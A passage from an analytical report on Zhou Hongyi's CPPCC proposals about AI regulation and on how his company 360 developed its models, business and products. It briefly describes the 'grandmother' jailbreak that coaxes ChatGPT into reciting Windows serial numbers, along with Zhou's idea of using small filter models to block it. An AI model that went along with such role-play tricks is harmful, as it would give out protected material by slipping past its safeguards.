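Sheehan's research makes it more believable in general that people outside the government can influence China's AI rules. He found that mid-level officials, scholars, journalists and technology companies helped shape the rules, along with the top leadership. He describes the process as a "policy funnel" with four layers. A change in the world, such as the release of ChatGPT, creates a problem. Party ideology and President Xi Jinping's priorities then limit the acceptable answers. Experts, journalists and companies debate what to do, and finally the bureaucracy writes the rules. Ideas can move back and forth between the layers.

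Sheehan traced some provisions to particular people. The technology company Tencent promoted the term "deep synthesis" as a harmless-sounding replacement for "deepfakes", and the regulators adopted it. In 2020 a magazine article, drawing on earlier work by Chinese sociologists, described how delivery apps endangered their riders. The public was outraged, and the rules on recommendation algorithms soon included protections for workers.

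These cases are convincing because each involves something specific that can be traced, either an unusual term or a complaint that had little to do with the rules' original purpose. Zhou's proposal left no such trace, since the phrase "Microsoft + OpenAI" does not appear in the Interim Measures and cooperation between industry and research is too common an idea to trace to one person.

In his 2023 paper, Sheehan names the organisations and scholars who mattered most in the debate. They include an institute at Tsinghua University and the China Academy for Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry. He does not list Zhou or 360. This is only weak evidence against their influence, since Sheehan finished the paper before the Interim Measures came out and did not try to name everyone involved.

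A reply from the department that handled Zhou's proposal would be much better evidence. No reply from a national ministry appears to be public, although some local governments publish theirs. One example is 上海市浦东新区科技和经济委员会's *对浦东新区政协七届四次会议第049号提案的答复* (2025), which answers a proposal from the federation of industry and commerce in Pudong, a district of Shanghai, on ways to speed up the development of large models. The district marked the result as "resolved or adopted" and set out its plans for computing centres and public computing services.

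Some of the projects the district listed in its reply were already under way, so "adopted" can mean that the government agreed with a suggestion it was already carrying out. But the reply at least shows that officials read the proposal and what they thought of it.

Zhou's company, 360, had other ways to influence the rules. It could comment on the draft, as anyone could, or help write the technical standards that explain how to comply. Any influence the company had in these ways would not show that the CPPCC proposal had an effect.

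### The connected-car precedent

Zhou implied to Cui that his 2022 proposal on connected vehicles had prompted the industry ministry's later call for a security system. He did not say where the ministry made this call, but he probably meant a guide to security standards that it issued that March.

The dates make this a weak example. Zhou submitted his proposal for permanent "digital crash tests" for connected cars during the March 2022 session, according to 中国贸易报 (2022). SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, reported that the ministry issued the guide on 7 March. But the guide's cover is dated February 2022, so the ministry had evidently finished it before the session.

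The ministry had also been working on the subject for months. A June 2021 draft of the guide already said that a security system for connected vehicles was urgently needed. That month the ministry also published a draft notice that would require companies to monitor connected vehicles for attacks, fix weaknesses and protect data (*Notice on Strengthening Cybersecurity Work in the Internet of Vehicles*, translated by Creemers and Chen, 2021).

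Zhou may have had a later announcement in mind, or an earlier proposal may have helped. Cui reports that Zhou had made proposals on connected vehicles in each of the previous two years, and one from March 2021 would have come before both drafts. But Zhou's claim was about 2022, when the ministry was finishing work it had started the year before.

### Two meanings of security

Zhou and the CAC also worried about different kinds of security. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "security" and "safety", and officials use it for everything from computer networks to political stability. For Zhou in March 2023 it mostly meant detecting attacks. He was concerned, for example, that small companies with weak defences would give hackers a way into larger ones.

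The Interim Measures deal mainly with what a model produces and how this might affect the public. A popular chatbot needs a security assessment because it could affect public opinion, however well it is protected against hackers. The measures don't cover a chatbot that only helps engineers inside one company, even if it is easy to hack.

The draft touched on Zhou's warning about hackers only in Article 19, which required providers to suspend or cut off users who wrote malicious software with their service. The final version replaced this with a general duty to act against illegal activities and no longer explicitly mentioned malicious software. Neither version mentioned self-aware machines, the danger Zhou described most dramatically.

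Article 3 of the final version is closer to his views because it gives equal weight to development and security. But Zhou's post on the pause letter had put development first, while the CAC was trying to balance the two, and Chinese officials often pair them this way.

Zhou first asked the government to regulate AI security in March 2024, eight months after the Interim Measures and too late to influence them. By then he was using "security" more broadly and warned of problems with AI's "technology, content and ethics", according to 360's compilation of his press coverage. China was still considering broader AI rules at the time. The State Council had announced in June 2023 that it would start preparing a national AI law, and Sheehan thought a draft might appear that year or the next. In February 2024, a week before Zhou's proposal, Sheehan wrote that China was still debating whether to have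 such a law.

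## What did 360 build, and did it follow the plan he proposed?

360 built its own large models and released one for anyone to download, but it followed Zhou's plan only in part. 360's version of the "Microsoft + OpenAI" pairing was a private agreement with another company, and within fifteen months that partner was one of 15 suppliers to a 360 product. There appears to have been no national open-source project of the kind he wanted. 360 moved from general models towards security, industry-specific models and, later, agents.

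### From prototype to public release

Zhou showed the first version of 360's chatbot on 29 March 2023, the day before he wrote that it was too early to worry about AI's risks. Yicai Global (2023) reported that he presented it at a digital security conference as a prototype to satisfy the audience's curiosity. It often made mistakes. For example, it gave Lionel Messi's goal total for Argentina as 100, when the right answer was 102.

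By 26 April the chatbot was called 360 Zhinao ("360 intelligent brain"), which English reports often translate as Smart Brain. Zhou demonstrated a multi-turn conversation, and users could test the system in 360's search engine, according to World Internet Conference's *360 Group* (2023). The chatbot ran on a model called 360GPT.

Zhinao 4.0 followed on 13 June. Lv (2023), in *China's Latest ChatGPT Rival Is 360 Zhinao 4.0*, reported that it could process text, pictures, speech and video, and that 360 had added it to its browser, search engine and security software. Ma (2023), in *360 upped ante in AI large language model*, wrote that 360's model was the first to pass an evaluation by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the industry ministry's think tank, but gave no score.

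Reports differ on the model's size. Li's *360 releases Smart Brain* gives it tens of billions of parameters, but according to Gelonghui (2024), 360 told investors in January 2024 that it had 100 billion. 360 had used the larger figure since spring 2023, so the smaller one is probably a translation error.

360 needed official clearance before it could open Zhinao to the public. *Chinese tech heavyweights release new AI language models* (Fan, 2023) lists Zhipu AI, but not 360, in the first group of companies and institutes to open their models, on 31 August 2023. Qian (2023), in *China's IFlytek, 360 Release AI-Powered LLMs to Public*, and Ye of Reuters both reported that Zhinao opened fully on 5 September. TMTPost's *Another 14 AI Large Models in Third Batch Registered With Regulator* (2024) gives the date as 20 September, but the two earlier reports are more reliable because they appeared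 at the time of the launch. Regulators approved a second 360 model, Qiyuan, in November 2023.

### The agreement with Zhipu AI

360 came closest to following Zhou's plan when it partnered with Zhipu AI, a company that grew out of research at Tsinghua University. On 16 May 2023 the two announced 360GLM, a model they were developing together. uSMART's *360與智譜AI宣佈戰略合作,共同研發千億級大語言模型“360GLM”* reproduces the announcement, which describes a model on the scale of a hundred billion parameters. Some English pages mistranslate this as a trillion. *360 And Zhipu AI Achieving strategic cooperation*, a poorly translated page from the 360 affiliate 360 Yifang Cloud, gives both "a billion level" and "a hundred billion scale".

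Zhipu brought a strong research record. A Stanford University centre evaluated 30 models in November 2022, and Zhipu's GLM-130B was the only one from Asia. Users had downloaded its smaller open model, ChatGLM-6B, more than 1.6 million times. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, expected 360 to help with training data, engineering, users and commercial sale. Zhou said the agreement drew on the relationship between Microsoft and OpenAI, and the two partnerships did divide tasks similarly.

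However, Zhou had proposed pairing large companies with "key research institutions" as part of a national effort. Zhipu was a start-up, and the announcement mentioned no ministry, public money or university. It also mentioned no investment by 360, whereas Microsoft had put billions of dollars into OpenAI. 360 continued to develop its own model, 360GPT, and called the combination a "dual engine". Because it had 360GPT to fall back on, it had less reason to commit to Zhipu's model.

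Little seems to have come of 360GLM, which does not appear in TMTPost's lists of approved models, although Zhipu's own GLM does. In August 2024 Zhou announced an "AI assistant" for 360's browser, search engine, security software and devices. It offered models from 15 companies, including Zhipu, Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek, according to TMTPost's *360宣布将智谱AI等15家大模型内置进360“AI助手”* (2024). 360 Security Technology's *2024 年年度报告* (2025) describes a "Collaboration-of-Experts" design, which combines several specialised models to improve the whole system.

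This made commercial sense because 360 could use whichever model suited a task and did not depend on one supplier. But it made 360 as much a distributor of other companies' models as a developer of its own. In April 2026 its online model shop, *SmartBrain API* (2026), listed a product under the Zhinao name that combined 360GPT with a DeepSeek model.

### Open models without a national project

In April 2024, 360 released 360Zhinao-7B, an open-weight model, meaning that developers could download its trained parameters and run it themselves. It had 7 billion parameters, far fewer than the model behind 360's chatbot. 360 trained it on 3.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly Chinese, English and computer code, according to the model's Hugging Face page, 360Zhinao.

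The page compares the base model with 14 others of similar size on 11 tests. 360's model came third with an average of 56.15, behind Zhipu's ChatGLM3-6B at 58.67 and InternLM2-7B at 58.01. It scored highest on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with 67.44. It was weaker at programming, scoring 35.98 on HumanEval against 53.05 for Alibaba's Qwen1.5-7B. One chat version could take in about 500,000 Chinese characters at once, which 360 described as the longest input of any Chinese open model at the time. In tests that hid one piece of information in a long text, that version found it more than 98 percent of the time.

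Anyone could reuse the code from the first release, but companies had to apply to 360 by email before using the model commercially. 360 made a later version, 360Zhinao3-7B, free for commercial use, according to *探索 360 智脑3*. The original base model has not become a widely shared foundation, at least on Hugging Face, where its page has shown 18 downloads in a month.

Zhou had asked for a national project, which a company's own release was not. State-backed institutions also developed models, but as individual projects. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory were both in the first group to receive clearance, and the laboratory's InternLM2-7B beat 360's model in 360's own comparison.

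Companies released most of the prominent open models on their own initiative, including Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's models and Kimi K2 from the start-up Moonshot. China thus got much of the shared technology Zhou wanted without the national projects he thought it needed. His broader argument for openness held up well, and 360 benefited when it built a product on DeepSeek's model.

### The turn to industry-specific models

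Within two weeks of launching Zhinao 4.0, Zhou was promoting models for particular industries and organisations. At a conference in June 2023 he said public models lacked industry knowledge, put data at risk, produced untrustworthy content and made costs hard to control, according to China Daily's *Building secure, trusted AI* (2023).

Zhou explained his alternative in a speech on 2 July, summarised in *Founder of Chinese internet security company 360 sees real opportunity* (Gao, 2023). An organisation would use several small models instead of one that did everything. It would train them on its own knowledge and industry data, and run them privately to keep its secrets in-house. Small models would also be cheaper. He now thought the real opportunity was in selling to enterprises.

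360 also had a strong business reason for the change. China already had at least 79 large models by May 2023, according to Ma, and several came from companies with far more money than 360. A Chongqing newspaper, 重庆商报 (2024), judged that 360 might not match the big companies in general models but had a natural advantage in combining models with security.

That August, 360 was testing a model trained on its records of past cyberattacks to decide whether an alert was a real attack or a false alarm. According to Huanqiu (2023), Zhou said the model was right more than 96 to 97 percent of the time, while a person did well to exceed 80 percent. He said 360 would start using it once it passed 99 percent. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how many attacks the model missed. If 97 of every 100 alerts were false alarms, a system that dismissed every alert would also be 97 percent accurate.

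Zhou also suggested using small models as filters for larger ones. His example was a trick in which a user asks ChatGPT to imitate a grandmother reading out Windows serial numbers as a lullaby. A filter could recognise the request or block the answer, and it would not need to contain any dangerous information itself.

360 soon released a security model and was offering industry-specific services to 20 sectors, according to Huanqiu's *《人工智能大模型体验报告2.0》发布*, a promotional article. In January 2024 the company told investors that customers were using its models for tax, tourism, business services and translation. This work was closer to Zhou's proposals on urban security and software for small firms than to his proposal on large models.

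### Where the AI business stands in 2026

360 had made agents the centre of its strategy by 2026. In February, Zhou said the company would keep focusing on them, according to Yicai Global (2026). In June, 360 launched Nano Work, a platform on which agents do office tasks. In August, Zhou told staff that 360 was going "All in Agent" and that managers' annual reviews would cover three results achieved with AI, DoNews reported.

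360's clearest strength in AI is still security. Its system Tulongfeng (图龙锋) reproduced 99.4 percent of the software vulnerabilities in CyberGym, a test of hacking skill, and ranked first, ahead of systems from OpenAI and Google. It has also found more than 15,000 vulnerabilities, according to CFi.CN's November 2026 summary of brokers' research. Zhou has reason to hurry because he expects large-model makers to wipe out traditional security companies, as he told TMTPost in June.

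360's finances have improved since 2022, although its revenue in 2025 was still below the level of that year:

| Period | Revenue (yuan) | Net profit or loss (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 9.52 billion | loss of about 2.2 billion |
| 2023 | 9.06 billion | loss of 492 million |
| 2024 | about 7.95 billion | loss |
| 2025 | 8.69 billion | profit of 263 million |
| January to September 2026 | 6.32 billion | profit of 324 million |

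The 2022 and 2023 figures come from 重庆商报, except the 2022 loss, which is calculated from its report that the loss shrank by 77.65 percent. The 2024 and 2025 figures come from DoNews' *360*, with 2024 revenue calculated from the growth rate. The latest figures come from 360 Security Technology's *2026年第三季度报告* (2026).

AI's contribution to the recovery is hard to determine. Income from value-added internet services rose 35 percent in the first half of 2026, and brokers credited agent products such as Nano AI and Nano Work, according to CFi.CN's *三六零盈利反转叠加AI Agent放量 增长逻辑重估* (2026). But this category also includes game distribution, as 360 Security Technology's *2023 年年度报告摘要* (2024) shows. The company attributed its profit for the first nine months to higher revenue and lower selling costs. In the third quarter, however, revenue fell 3.9 percent from a year earlier and net profit fell 32 percent.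 360 blamed the fall in profit on lower income from its stakes in other companies, but that does not explain the fall in revenue.

### Zhou's commercial interest

Zhou made his 2023 proposals when his company badly needed new business. It had just lost about 2.2 billion yuan, and online advertising, which still brought in half its revenue in 2023, was shrinking. Large models gave investors a new reason to buy the shares. On 30 March 2023, the day after the demonstration with the Messi error, the shares rose by the daily limit of 10 percent before closing up 2.4 percent at 16.85 yuan. They gained another 5.5 percent on the day of the Zhinao 4.0 launch. But on 6 September, the day after Zhinao opened to the public, they closed at 11.06 yuan, about a third below their 30 March close.

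His proposals also matched what 360 sold or was about to sell. He asked the state to support large models, and 360 showed one within weeks. He also asked the state to support software services for small firms, and in April he called such firms China's untapped market for GPT-style models.

Government subsidies to 360 rose from 112 million yuan in 2022 to 349 million in 2023. The 2023 subsidies were less than 4 percent of revenue, but without them the company would have lost roughly 840 million yuan that year instead of 492 million. The published figures do not connect the increase to Zhou's proposals.

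In Zhou's defence, the CPPCC includes business leaders partly because they know their industries, and someone who has run a security company for nearly two decades will naturally propose work that such a company could do. Liu Qingfeng of iFlytek also asked for measures that would help his own firm. Some of Zhou's requests would have helped his competitors too, especially the open-source projects, which any company could have used.

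This is a good reason not to dismiss the proposals just because Zhou made them. But they still need independent evidence, particularly where he asked the state to favour "leading" companies or said that only AI could defend against AI. Officials could reasonably accept his description of a threat and still get advice from someone else on which products to buy.

### Failures in 360's own products

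In August 2024, a parent in Henan province posted the answer a 360 children's smartwatch gave when asked whether Chinese people were the smartest in the world. The answer mocked Chinese people's faces, called some of them the stupidest in the world and questioned whether China had invented the compass, gunpowder, papermaking and printing. 360's shares fell 3.69 percent the next day, according to RADII's *Tech Firm Qihoo 360 Faces Scandal Over Smartwatch's Racist “AI Hallucination”*.

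Zhou replied that the watch used technology from May 2022, had taken the text from public websites and had not used AI in the strict sense. According to VOA's *Smartwatch insults Chinese as authorities struggle to tame AI* (2024), he said 360 had removed the harmful material and was upgrading the software to an AI version. China Media Project's *China's AI Hallucination Challenge* (2024) cast doubt on his account because 360's online shop advertised the watch as having "AI voice support".

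Zhou's explanation is believable because the answer began by naming 360's search engine as its source, and a device can use AI to recognize speech even when its answers come from a search. It is therefore doubtful that the answer was a hallucination. Failing to check what a children's product would say was still a serious lapse, and upgrading the product to generative AI could introduce new errors. OECD's *Chinese Children's AI Watches Spout Offensive and False Content* (2024) records similar answers from devices made by Xiaomi and Little Genius.

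The other documented failure, more embarrassing for a security company, was a leaked private key, the secret file a server uses to prove its identity. In March 2026, 360 launched Security Claw, an assistant based on the open-source agent OpenClaw, and Zhou promised that it would "never leak passwords", according to Neowin's *China's biggest cybersecurity firm accidentally leaked an SSL key* (2026). The security researcher Lukasz Olejnik then pointed out that the installer contained the key, so anyone who downloaded the program could extract it.

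DomainTools' *Exposure of TLS Private Key for Myclaw 360* (2026) confirmed that the key was genuine by matching it to the public certificate. An attacker with the key might have been able to impersonate 360's servers, read users' conversations with the assistant or send users malicious updates. On 16 March 360 obtained a new certificate with a different key.

GMT8 Press' *360 responded to the "Security lobster" private key leakage* reported that 360 admitted a mistake in the release process. The company said the certificate only protected communication between programs on the user's own computer, so the leak had no substantial effect on accounts, passwords or devices. DomainTools thought the program instead used that address to contact 360's remote servers, but it did not establish whether 360 had used the exposed key on a working server or whether an attacker had obtained it. There is no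 evidence that the leak harmed anyone.

### How fast did China catch up?

Zhou revised his estimate of China's lag several times. On 25 March 2023, he told a government-organised forum that Chinese models were two to three years behind GPT-4 and that no technical barrier was insurmountable, according to China Banking News (2023). On 13 June, at the launch of Zhinao 4.0, he took back his statement that China was two years behind ChatGPT. He said Chinese models already matched GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and were approaching GPT-4 "at a rate beyond imagination".

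By March 2024 he was more cautious again. In *Adviser urges focus on AI security* (Cui, 2024), he said China would struggle to surpass GPT-4 for now but could close the gap within one to two years. He expected other developers' open-source projects to help.

The forecasts of March 2023 and March 2024, which both pointed to about 2025 or early 2026, were good. According to 360's model shop, a version of DeepSeek-V3 scored higher on tests of mathematics and programming than GPT-4.5, a successor to GPT-4 from early 2025. In July 2025 Shenzhen Government Online reported a developer's test in which Kimi K2 did slightly better at coding than Claude Sonnet 4, a leading American model released that May. The optimism of June 2023 was premature, as Zhou's own estimate nine months later suggests.

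Matching GPT-4 was easier than catching up with American companies, which kept improving their models. As of December 2026, the strongest public models are still American, and the best Chinese open-weight models are some months behind, compared with two to three years in 2023. 360's own general models did little to narrow the gap. The companies that did the most to narrow it, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, did not need the partnership with a research institution that Zhou had recommended.

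Zhou has since put more emphasis on price. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026, he said that China's costs were four to eight times lower and that this could let it set AI prices worldwide, according to Sina's *54岁360创始人周鸿祎：中国AI凭4-8倍成本差抢全球定价权，能否改写产业规则？* (2026). A company that sells agents built partly on other firms' models would benefit from low prices even if the best model were still American.
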